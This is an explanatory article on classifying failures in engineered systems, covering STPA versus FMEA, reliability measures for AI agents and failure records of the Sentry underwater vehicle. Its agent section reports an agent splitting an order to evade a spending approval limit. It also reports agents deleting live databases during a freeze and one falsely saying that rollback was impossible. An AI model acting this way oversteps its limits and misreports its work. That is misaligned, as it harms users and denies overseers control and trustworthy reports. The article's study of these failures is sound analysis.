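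They argue that software has made those conditions much rarer. In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took these cars on a ferry with the engines off, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, which worked perfectly and disabled the cars. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

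Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, which somebody or something has to control. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and is supposed to keep it within certain limits. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. An accident happens when control is inadequate. The reason may be a broken part, or it may be what Leveson calls a dysfunctional interaction, in which parts that each meet their specification together produce a dangerous result. Unlike the philosophers' "dysfunction", this kind does not require a defective part.

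Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999. It was to use rocket engines for the last part of its descent, and the software had to shut them down as soon as sensors in the legs detected the landing. When the legs unfolded during the descent, as planned, the movement produced a brief false signal. Engineers knew this could happen, but the software requirements didn't include it. The programmers had also started the landing software early to spread the load on the processor. The software therefore registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, says that the lander hit the ground at 50 mph and that no component had failed.

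The lander sent no data during its descent, so this account is a reconstruction, which investigators called the most probable cause. If it is right, no component failed, but Avižienis and colleagues would still say that the lander did, and so would Smith, since the mission required it to survive the landing. In ISO's vocabulary, the missing requirement would be the insufficiency of specification, and the unfolding of the legs would be the triggering condition.

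Leveson's point concerns prevention. More reliable parts would not have saved the lander. Nor would voting among three copies of the same software.

### STPA on the robot and the glass door

Leveson built the method System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on this theory. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. Suppose the hospital has a sliding glass door with its own small controller. The robot sends a radio request to open the door, and the controller replies "open".

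**Step 1: define the purpose.** The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. Here they are injury to a person (L-1), damage to the robot or the building (L-2) and medicine that arrives too late (L-3). It then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances:

- H-1: the robot does not keep a safe distance from people and obstacles (L-1, L-2)
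- H-2: the robot does not complete a delivery in time (L-3)

"The scanner cannot detect glass" doesn't belong on this list of hazards, because it is a possible cause of H-1. Naming a part this early makes it easier to overlook other causes. The team turns each hazard into a constraint by inverting it, so H-1 becomes the rule that the robot must keep a safe distance from people and obstacles. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards.

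The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Pharmacy staff are at the top and send delivery orders to the planning software, which sends commands to the drive and requests to the door controller. Feedback goes the other way. The software receives distances from the scanner, speed from the wheels and the reply from the door, and it sends progress reports to the pharmacy. The team also notes the software's process model, the stored information about the surroundings on which it bases its commands, which here includes whether the door is open.

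**In step 3, the team finds the unsafe control actions.** It considers four ways each command can be unsafe. The table shows these for the command to brake. The robot drives at 1 m/s and slows by 1 m/s every second, so it needs half a metre to stop.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The software does not command braking when a closed glass door is ahead (H-1) |
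| Giving it | The software commands braking while the robot is in the doorway and the door is closing (H-1) |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software commands braking when the closed door is less than half a metre away (H-1) |
| Ending it too soon or continuing it too long | The software releases the brake before the door is fully open (H-1), or keeps the robot waiting long after it has opened (H-2) |

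Each entry states the circumstances that make the command unsafe, because braking can be dangerous in one place and essential in another. Leveson and Thomas insist that the entry describe the actual circumstances. "When a closed glass door is ahead" is correct, but "when the software has wrongly recorded the door as open" is a cause and belongs in the next step.

**Step 4: explain how each could happen.** Some scenarios explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, and others explain why a safe command might not have the intended effect. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) uses a diagram of possible causes for this step, including late or missing feedback, inaccurate measurements, wrong process models, conflicting commands from two controllers and component failures. Four possible scenarios for the robot follow.

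- The scanner's light passes through the glass, so the process model contains a clear path.
- The door controller replies "open" as soon as its motor starts. The door takes four seconds to open, but a robot two metres away arrives after two.
- The software commands braking in time, but a cleaner has just mopped the floor and the wheels slide.
- The brake has worn out.

The team turns these scenarios into requirements. The second might lead to a rule that the robot must not enter a doorway until one of its own sensors detects that the door is fully open.

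Only the last scenario involves a broken part. The first was already in the robot's FMEA, as a partial function of the scanner, so an FMEA team can find a functional insufficiency if somebody thinks of it. The second would be harder to find that way. The door controller is specified to acknowledge requests, which it does promptly, and the robot is specified to drive on when the door replies "open". A team using early function, the extra mode proposed by Campean and colleagues, might ask whether the reply could come too early, but it would first have to notice that the two manufacturers meant different things by "open".

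### Comparisons with FMEA

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older techniques, their method, STPA, found all the causes that the others found and many more, which often involved software or no failure at all. They also write that it took much less time and money. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence.

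Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested some of this with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students at random into three groups of seven and asked them to find safety requirements for the software in a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Every group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis (which works backwards from an accident through combinations of events), each on a different system.

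| Technique | Mean share of requirements found | Mean share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |

The students therefore found about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but took about 23% longer. The extra time contradicts the handbook's claim about cost, at least for beginners, though they found slightly more requirements per hour with STPA. They rated STPA as better suited to the task, but their ratings of how easy the two methods were to use or understand did not differ significantly.

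The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", is a weaker measure of what each technique missed than that name suggests. They divided the number of requirements from one technique by the total from all three. They had no complete list of correct requirements to compare against, so a requirement that all three groups overlooked didn't lower any technique's score. The three means also add up to exactly 1. Either no two techniques ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or requirements that appeared on several lists were counted several times. In the second case, the figures show which technique produced the longest list, but not whether the STPA list contained everything on the FMEA list.

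Each group also wrote one common list per system, so the comparison is based on nine lists. But all three techniques were tested with the same groups and systems, and the result supports the modest claim that STPA prompts inexperienced people to write more software requirements.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a 2014 case study in which Leveson and several colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared it with ARP 4761, a standard aerospace procedure that includes FMEA and fault trees. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. This comes closer to describing what the standard process missed, but Leveson invented STPA and her own team made the comparison.

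### Probabilities, analysts and stopping points

An STPA report doesn't include estimates of likelihood, so a hospital with money for only one improvement can't use it to tell whether robots are more likely to hit the glass door or slide on a wet floor.

Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people don't fail at random, so the figures engineers calculate for them mean little. Khlaaf made a similar point about software failure rates. Leveson and Thomas add that even hardware estimates can be badly wrong. The maker of an airliner's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

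The battery example can also support the other side. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours in those two weeks, the expected number of events was 0.001, and the chance of two or more was about one in two million. Because the estimate was a number, anyone could see that it was wrong, whereas a statement that venting "could occur" would have been consistent with both incidents. The wet floor also shows that not everything in a control structure is software, and the hospital can count how often its floors are wet.

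Some engineers combine the approaches. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), on electric aircraft that take off vertically, cites work that joins STPA to FMEA for road vehicles, to fault trees for groups of mobile robots, and to Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one event depends on others. STPA can then supply the scenarios, and the other method can quantify those where numbers make sense. The team can also rank STPA's results by the losses they lead to, as Leveson and Thomas suggest. This ranks injuries above late medicine, but it doesn't help the hospital prioritize between two scenarios that both end with somebody being hit.

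The result also depends on who does the analysis. If the team leaves the door controller out of its diagram, it will probably never consider the misleading reply. Leveson and Thomas answer that the steps overlap, so analysts often catch a mistake from one step in another. For instance, if an analyst wrongly labels a command as feedback, the third step will skip it, but the fourth will still consider what happens if it is late or missing. They also say that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete. Even if they are right, this guarantees only that the columns of the table cover every possibility. Analysts still have to think of the circumstances, such as a closed glass door. According to the handbook, a control structure doesn't usually show physical relationships such as how close two parts are or how fire might spread, so a team could complete all four steps without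 noticing that the robot's battery sits beside a hot motor controller.

FMEA also depends on its team, but the work is roughly complete once the team has considered every listed failure mode for every function. STPA has no such stopping point, because an analyst can always divide a controller into smaller ones and look for further causes. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), for example, extends STPA to the development of a machine-learning system and to the detailed functions inside it. In a comparison on one such system, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that the extended version found, but the extended version was more complex and took longer. A still more detailed version might have found more.

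Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a very simple diagram and adding detail where it is useful, so that a team at least covers the broad problems before time runs out. ISO 21448 has a firmer rule, which lets developers stop when the evidence meets their acceptance criterion. But a criterion such as one accident per so many kilometres requires an estimate of how often accidents will happen, and Leveson doubts that anyone can calculate this kind of number for software.

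## The view that software agents need categories for conduct

Suppose the hospital's pharmacy has a software agent that reorders medicines. The agent may place orders of up to £1,000, and a pharmacist has to approve anything larger. When insulin runs low, the agent works out that the pharmacy needs £2,400 worth and places three orders of £800. The insulin arrives on time, and a month later the pharmacist learns from the invoices what happened.

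The agent clearly went wrong when it spent money that nobody had authorised it to spend. But it can still reorder medicines, its ability to do so isn't intermittent, and any other copy might have done the same. "Misfunction" is the closest category, but it describes harmful side effects, not missing permission. On this view, categories based on lost or impaired function are not enough for agents that plan their own steps and use tools. Engineers also need to classify an agent's conduct, meaning whether it stayed within its authority while doing the task.

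*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. An airline's customer service agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nobody is harmed, but a stranger who guessed a reference could get through the same way. A test that checked only the final booking would record a success.

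Such a test can also penalise good conduct, as when the pharmacy agent stops to ask for approval and so has not yet bought any insulin. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is unsupported and refers the matter to a person. They count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. They also cite an experiment on agents that delegate work to other agents. In some hierarchies, longer chains of delegation led to more violations of authority even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

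### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues look for failures at four levels. The pharmacy examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Failure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The agent misreads a delivery note and records 500 vials as 50 | Check the figure against the supplier's own record |
| Operational loop | The supplier's website is slow, so the agent keeps retrying and buys the same insulin six times | A fixed program that controls the order of steps and allows each purchase only once |
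| Agentic conduct | The agent splits an order to avoid the approval limit | A spending check outside the agent, which adds up related orders |
| Network and governance | The agent passes the job to a purchasing agent, and its summary leaves out the need for approval | Check the purchase against the pharmacist's original authorisation |

The important distinction here is between the second level, the loop, and the third, conduct. An engineer assessing the loop asks whether the agent followed its rules for checking and stopping, while one assessing conduct asks whether the agent had authority to take the resulting actions. The split order could pass at the level of the loop if the only check there compares each order with £1,000.

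A single incident can involve failures at several levels. Agents under test have taken unauthorised actions against real systems, and Pan and colleagues find failures at all four levels in those incidents. Counting failures by level would therefore count some incidents several times.

Pan and colleagues reject treating the agent as a moral subject, although the word "conduct" may suggest that it is to blame. They recommend describing its job as carefully as a junior operator's, with lists of permitted tools, prohibited actions and steps that need a person's confirmation. They would then restrict its access as if it were an untrusted account. Training can encourage an agent to follow the rules, but they want permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive.

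Adding a second agent to check the first may not solve the problem. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, much as three identical scanners would all miss the same glass door.

### An FMEA for AI systems

Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis to find such problems before an agent goes into service. Their summary table lists twelve failure modes, with the level, typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. Four of them are given here, slightly shortened.

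| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | 1–2 | Fragile instructions, sensitivity to data formats | Results change a lot when someone rephrases a request | Format checks, a safe fallback mode |
| Corrupted or stale memory | 2 | No rule for ageing or conflicting entries | The agent reuses outdated information | Filter what enters memory, let old entries expire |
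| Unsafe actions | 2–3 | Ambiguous procedure, excess permissions, mistaken target, no way to undo | Actions outside the task, attempts to delete things | Minimal permissions, an independent check, confirmation, rollback |
| Information loss between agents | 4 | Summaries, free-form messages | Critical facts disappear in a handoff | Structured messages, fewer handoffs |

The split order belongs in the third row. None of its three purchases looks suspicious by itself, so a rule that checks one action at a time will miss them. Pan and colleagues recommend combining fixed rules with a monitor that checks the whole sequence, because ordinary actions can add up to something outside the task.

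Unlike the car makers' version, this table has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, so a team can't use it to decide which row to deal with first. Its warning signs appear while the agent is working, whereas the car makers' detection rating concerns tests before production. Some of the twelve "failure modes" are really causes. For example, a hostile environment with planted false instructions is something that happens to an agent rather than a way it goes wrong. Rausand's complaint about data sources that list corrosion as a failure mode applies here too.

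A team that wanted an occurrence rating for software agents would have trouble finding the data. Pan and colleagues can estimate trends in how often driverless cars drop out of autonomous mode because the makers report mileage as well as events. They know of no comparable field record for software agents. Such a record would have to include the number of tool calls or hours of work as well as the failures.

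### Measuring reliability separately from success

Laboratory tests can supply some of the missing numbers. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed fields such as aviation and nuclear power and found four recurring aspects of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve measures, each from 0 to 1 and meant to be independent of how many tasks an agent completes.

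For consistency, they run every task five times. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the outcome score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and they average this over all tasks. Take two agents that both succeed in 60% of runs. The first always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, so p is 1 or 0 each time and its score is 1. The second succeeds in three of the five runs on every task, so p is 0.6 and its score is 0.04. An operator could give the first agent only the work it can do, but there is no safe subset of tasks for the second. Other consistency measures compare the kinds of action an agent takes from run to run, the order in which it takes them, and how much time and money it uses.

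Robustness is the agent's success rate under some disturbance divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into the agent's tools, changed the format of its data and reworded its instructions without changing their meaning. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the task scores 0.9.

Predictability depends on the confidence an agent reports after each task. An agent that reports 70% every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. Their combined score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the reported confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. If it reported 95%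 on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.97.

Safety is the aspect that covers conduct. Another AI model reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where a minor violation has severity 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a major one 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with the other aspects could hide a rare disaster. But the safety score is itself an average. An agent with minor violations in 7 of 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.07 × 0.25 = 0.9825. One with three minor violations and a single major one, such as exposing a customer's data, gets exactly the same score. Their separate counts of minor, medium and major violations are more informative.

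Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The first set, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

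Over those two years, success rates rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They coped well with broken tools, but many remained sensitive to rewording. Their confidence matched their success rates better than before, though on GAIA it did not distinguish successes from failures any better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to tackle a task.

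This problem might disappear as models get better, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails would not have the problem, but point out that current agents are far from that. The problem could still shrink before agents stop failing, because an agent that succeeds 98% of the time on every task scores about 0.92 for consistency, however its failures are distributed.

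Newer models broke the rules much less often, while their consistency improved little. This is some evidence that conduct is separate from performance. However, the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is an ordinary mistake in doing the job rather than a case of an agent exceeding its authority. The test also used two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and an AI judge, so it provides little evidence of how often agents overstep their authority at work.

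### Bug reports and public incidents

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes from 40 open-source repositories of agent software. They examined a random sample of 385 faults by hand and sorted them into 34 types.

Most of these faults would be familiar to any programmer. Of the 361 root causes that Shah and colleagues tabulated, 28.0% were data schema mismatches, in which one component produces data in a form that another isn't written to handle. In one case, a function returned nothing when the next step needed a pair of values, and the program crashed. Another 21.9% were dependency drift, in which outside software that the agent relies on changes or stops being compatible. One agent framework wouldn't install on Windows because a library it needed didn't support Windows.

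Only 24 faults showed up as odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or departing from its assigned role. In half of these, the root cause was the difficulty of tracking the agent's stored state across many steps.

Shah and colleagues then asked 145 practitioners to rate the 34 types for relevance to their work. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and about 84% of respondents said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Some wanted more attention to output that looks right but is logically wrong, to misunderstandings between agents, and to work that gets stuck waiting for a person's approval.

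None of the study's 14 broader categories is for agents that exceed their authority. This does not show that agents rarely do so, because the sample consists of problems that developers reported and resolved in a code repository. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. A pharmacist who discovers three suspicious invoices would probably complain to the hospital, and the complaint might never reach a programmer.

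In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived 12 failure modes from 695 publicly reported incidents of harm and controversy in two databases. In the largest group, with 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

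Wang and colleagues also coded how much the system did by itself. In 453 incidents, the user took part in each step (low autonomy), and in the other 242 the system took the lead (high autonomy). All 12 modes occurred at both levels, but in different forms. At low autonomy, a student asked an image tool for a more professional portrait, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She could see the result and reject it. At high autonomy, the system paid for the journalist's eggs before the journalist could reject the purchase.

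Some modes were much more common at one level of autonomy. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no time to stop it, 54 were at high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. By contrast, 49 of the 54 incidents of unhealthy dependence on a system were at low autonomy.

These counts don't show how common each mode is, because they depend on what journalists and others chose to report. The finding that no mode was confined to high autonomy is also weaker than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues developed the modes from incidents that were mostly at low autonomy. They acknowledge that a different mix of incidents might have produced different categories.

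Their study also suggests that "conduct" may not be the right word. Several of the modes, such as having no way to undo an action, describe the user's position rather than anything the agent did. Wang and colleagues argue that the form of a failure depends heavily on how much an agent can do before a person next gets involved. Whoever deploys the agent decides this. If Operator had only been able to report prices, the same request would have produced a list of egg prices.

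### Classifying the Replit and Kiro cases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder who had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that it could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of live and development databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

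The second case is a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported, according to Reuters, that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours, and an Amazon employee told it that engineers had let the agent work without intervention. The Stack quotes the employee as calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

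Amazon disputes much of this. It says the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, and that the newspaper's report of a second outage is false. GeekWire quotes the company as blaming "a misconfigured role", meaning an engineer's account had wider permissions than it should have. Amazon said this could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

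| Definition | Replit | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (loss of a function until someone restores it) | Applies to the database, but not to the agent | Applies to Cost Explorer, but not to the agent |
| Malfunction (intermittent irregularity) | No sign of one | No sign of one |
| Dysfunction (a unit falls short of its type) | No sign that this copy was worse than others | No sign that this copy was worse than others |
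| Failure in Smith's sense (breach of a criterion) | Yes, if a user's order to stop is a criterion | Yes for the service; disputed for the agent |
| Functional insufficiency | Arguably, since the product did not enforce the freeze | Arguably, in the rules for access |
| Conduct failure | Yes | Disputed |

The older definitions apply mostly to the things the agents damaged. Only the broad sense of "failure" and the conduct category clearly cover what the Replit agent did.

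The false statement about rollback is harder to classify. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. Pan and colleagues list unsupported statements as component failures and breaches of honesty as conduct failures. They want to judge conduct by what an observer can see, but the agent's words would have been the same in either case.

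In the Kiro case, the two sides disagree about which event matters. If Amazon is right about the permissions, the misconfigured role was a fault that lay dormant until something used it. But a system can permit an action that nobody has authorised, just as a cleaner's key may open the pharmacy's safe. Pan and colleagues list excess permissions as one cause of unsafe actions, so Amazon's explanation doesn't rule out a conduct failure. Settling that would require knowing what the engineers had asked Kiro to do and whether the task included deleting the environment. Wang and colleagues classify the case as overextended authority, but they rely on reports that Amazon disputes.

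### "Dysfunction" in the psychiatric sense

Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) uses "dysfunction" in another sense, for recurring patterns of AI behaviour that it names by analogy with psychiatric disorders. It does not claim that software can be mentally ill. Its term for fluent, plausible falsehoods, for instance, is "synthetic confabulation", which might apply to the agent's statement about rollback.

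With a shared name for a pattern, people who report incidents can describe them in the same way, and an engineer can search for similar cases before anyone knows the cause. Psychiatrists also often work from symptoms when they can't identify an underlying mechanism.

The label is less helpful for choosing a repair. The agent may have had no information about rollback, relied on an outdated note in its memory, or misread a tool's error message, and each problem would need a different fix. The bug reports in Shah and colleagues' study suggest that strange behaviour often has a mundane cause. If half of such cases come from badly managed state, an engineer should check the logs before considering a disorder.

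The analogy could also lead people to treat an agent's account of itself as a patient's testimony. Tom's Hardware reports that the Replit agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking". A psychiatrist would explore such a statement from a patient, but Pan and colleagues warn that a model can produce a fluent explanation after the event that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision. Masad's main remedy, keeping the agent away from live databases during development, would have worked whether or not anything like panic occurred.

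This sense also conflicts with that of Floridi and colleagues. If every copy of a model confabulated equally often, they would not call any copy dysfunctional. A diagnosis of the whole model would be closer to what car makers call a functional insufficiency.

### Are conduct failures just specification failures?

A sceptic can say that none of this requires a new category. If the specification forbids changes during a freeze, an agent that deletes a database during one has broken the specification, which Smith's definition covers. If the specification omits freezes, it is incomplete, and ISO's insufficiency of specification covers that, at least where the result is hazardous. An STPA team could also list "deletes data while a freeze is in force" as an unsafe control action without using the word "conduct". Amazon's remark about "any developer tool" applies the same reasoning to Kiro.

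This seems right as a point about definitions. People can write down what an agent is authorized to do, and an agent that exceeds that authority fails to do what they required.

Supporters of this view reply that an ordinary specification works differently for an agent. When a programmer writes a spending limit into conventional software, the program enforces it. Giving an agent the limit as an instruction often does not ensure that it is enforced. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. Lemkin had specified the freeze clearly, and repeating it more clearly might not have saved his database. The system lacked a barrier that did not depend on the agent's compliance.

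Agents also choose their own steps, so the people who specify the task can't foresee all the ways of doing it. For example, each purchase in the split order complied with the written limit of £1,000. If the hospital added a rule against splitting orders, the agent could still take out a subscription for £200 of insulin a week. Pan and colleagues therefore want an agent to have only the permissions its task needs, instead of broad access and a growing list of prohibitions.

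The sceptic can correctly answer that a list of permissions is also a specification. But someone who classes the split order as "incomplete specification" may respond by writing a better instruction, while someone who classes it as "conduct" is more likely to ask what the agent was able to buy. A monthly cap on the pharmacy's account with the supplier, set by a person and that the agent cannot change, would limit the cost of both the split order and the subscription.

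## Can the categories be told apart in field records?

The hospital robots were easy to classify as failed or malfunctioning because the examples gave the causes. People who run real machines usually start with a log entry, such as a record that a sonar stopped sending data at 4:10, and have to work out the cause. If careful readers of the same log keep putting the same event into different categories, the definitions may not be much use for sorting real events, even if they are tidy.

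*What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to sort such events. It classifies the failures of Sentry, an uncrewed vehicle from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) that maps the seabed, using reports on 445 of its dives, which total about 5,400 hours of work.

### What happened on 445 dives

Lindzey (2020) describes a typical dive. The crew launches Sentry with weights that make it sink at about 0.6 m/s. It drops the weights when its sonar detects the seabed, follows pre-programmed survey lines for 8 to 20 hours or more, and then floats back up. Even on a perfect dive, people intervene twice, the first time to correct the vehicle's estimate of its position. The operators write a report after each cruise. For example, *Sentry Operations Report for the 2011 Jurassic Ocean Crust Magnetic Survey* (Kinsey, Kaiser and colleagues,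 2012) gives the vehicle's configuration, its sensor performance, and statistics and a narrative for each dive.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues before, during or after the dive | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted mid-dive | 24 | 5.4% |

At least one "failure event" occurred on 192 dives, and 24 of those dives, or one in eight, ended in mission failure. A failure event is any departure from the anticipated plan, which is broader than any definition of failure given so far. Shortening a dive because of a storm counts, even though nothing is wrong with the vehicle. The definition also greatly affects the reliability figures. Sentry had a dive with a failure event about once every 28 hours, but an aborted dive only once every 225 hours.

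Scientists who use the data don't always see 95% of missions completed. UNOLS's *Summary of 2025 Sentry Debriefs* (2025), from a consortium of American oceanographic institutions, covers four cruises. On one, only five of twelve planned dives were successful. The sonar that maps the seabed failed on one dive, and the motors that move the steering fins failed on three. The cruise also lost three days to bad weather and two to a shipping delay. This was one bad cruise, and the two figures have different denominators, because a planned dive cancelled for weather never produces a dive report.

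People can also disagree about whether a completed dive succeeded. *Failure Rates and Failure Reduction Efforts* (2018), which covers more than 400 Sentry dives between 2009 and 2016, adopts a "mission focused view of failure" because the vehicle's job is to deliver data. On that view, a dive may be a failure if Sentry follows every line but its sonar is broken. Such cases are common. In UNOLS's *Mid-2018 AUV Sentry Debriefs* (2018), which cover two cruises, the mapping sonar and its back-up failed on five dives.

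### Abortive, deviative and degradative effects

Thierauf and Scheutz describe each failure by its cause, its conditions (such as how long it lasts) and its effect on the mission. They distinguish three kinds of effect. The last two columns of the table are an interpretation.

| Effect | Meaning | Nearest earlier category | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortive | The mission has irrecoverably failed, usually because a critical system has | Failure | The mission is lost, but the vehicle may be fit to dive again the next day |
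| Deviative | A behaviour does not lead to the expected next state: the vehicle leaves its path, misses a target or repeats a pattern | Malfunction | The deviation may last for the whole dive |
| Degradative | Operation is not noticeably affected yet, but may be later | A dormant fault, or what Compagno and Borgo call a failure mechanism | There is no comparison with other units, so this is not dysfunction |

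The records partly support the control engineers' division by duration. Most of the failures were intermittent, such as a program that crashed and restarted automatically. More than one in five were constant, such as the total loss of a sensor, and these were generally associated with aborted missions. But constant faults and aborted missions match only loosely. If the one in five refers to the 192 dives, at least 39 dives had a constant fault and only 24 were aborted, so on at least 15 dives a constant fault did not end the mission. A dead thruster, for example, will not recover during the dive, but the control software can compensate for the drift and Sentry can carry on.

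Degradative effects are those that may cause harm later, but they are easy to mistake for dysfunction or for the degraded mode of a machine that has already slowed down. A badly tuned controller may strain the hardware for months while the vehicle still follows every survey line straight. Poor line-following may drain the battery, which matters only if the vehicle runs short of power near the end of its mission.

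An engineer also could not find dysfunction in Sentry's records by comparing it with its fleet, because it is a single vehicle. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) has the kind of data such a comparison needs, with 9,834 episodes from 96 robots and failed trials recorded separately from system errors. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their episodes, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. An engineer would still have to check that robots 6 and 7 had the same tasks and conditions as the others before calling them dysfunctional.

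### One bad cable, several categories

On another of the 2025 cruises, Sentry's descent weight failed to release four times. Sentry hit the seabed three times before the crew could force the weight to drop, and one impact damaged the head of the strobe light. According to UNOLS, the remaining photographs of the seabed received only half the expected light. The cause was a bad cable, which the operators have since replaced.

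Each time the weight stuck, Sentry lost a required function until somebody intervened, so each case was a failure in the working sense. Over the cruise, the release mechanism worked on some dives and not on others, so it malfunctioned. Thierauf and Scheutz list contact with the seabed among environmental causes, but here a hardware fault led to the contact. The damage to the strobe could count as a degradative effect on the dive when it happened, and as a cause of trouble on every later dive with photography.

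All of these labels are defensible because they apply to different steps in the chain of events and different periods. Two people who agree on everything that happened could still fill in the log differently unless they have a rule for what counts as one event. The rule would also affect the totals, since the cable could account for one failure, four failures or a dozen poor sets of photographs.

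### Agreement between classifiers

Thierauf and Scheutz used two language models to categorise the failures in the reports. The models' outputs matched for 264 of 387 categorisations (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 themselves.

Whether 68% is good depends on how often the models would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

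κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two readers choose among four equally common causes, they would agree 25% of the time by guessing, so an observed agreement of 68% gives a κ of about 0.58, which is moderate. If they instead decide whether a fault is intermittent or constant, and both answer "intermittent" 78% of the time, they would agree by chance in 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%, of cases, and the same 68% gives a κ of only about 0.07. An agreement of 68% could therefore mean that the models mostly applied the same distinctions or that they did little better than guessing.

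People have agreed more on simpler questions. In *FPV-CRASH* (2026), a collection of drone videos, two annotators reached a κ of 0.88 on whether a clip contained an impact they could mark. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), three people labelled drone flights as safe or unsafe and the drone's decisions as certain or uncertain. They disagreed on 10.5% of flights in one set and 6.5% in another, mostly in borderline cases.

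These results don't show that people would agree about Sentry. It is easier to judge whether a drone hit something than why a sonar stopped. *FPV-CRASH* also leaves out ambiguous clips, along with uncontrolled descents and blackouts in which no contact is visible or highly credible. These exclusions are reasonable for a dataset about crashes, but they remove many of the events on which annotators would probably have disagreed. An operator who has to account for every dive can't leave out ambiguous events.

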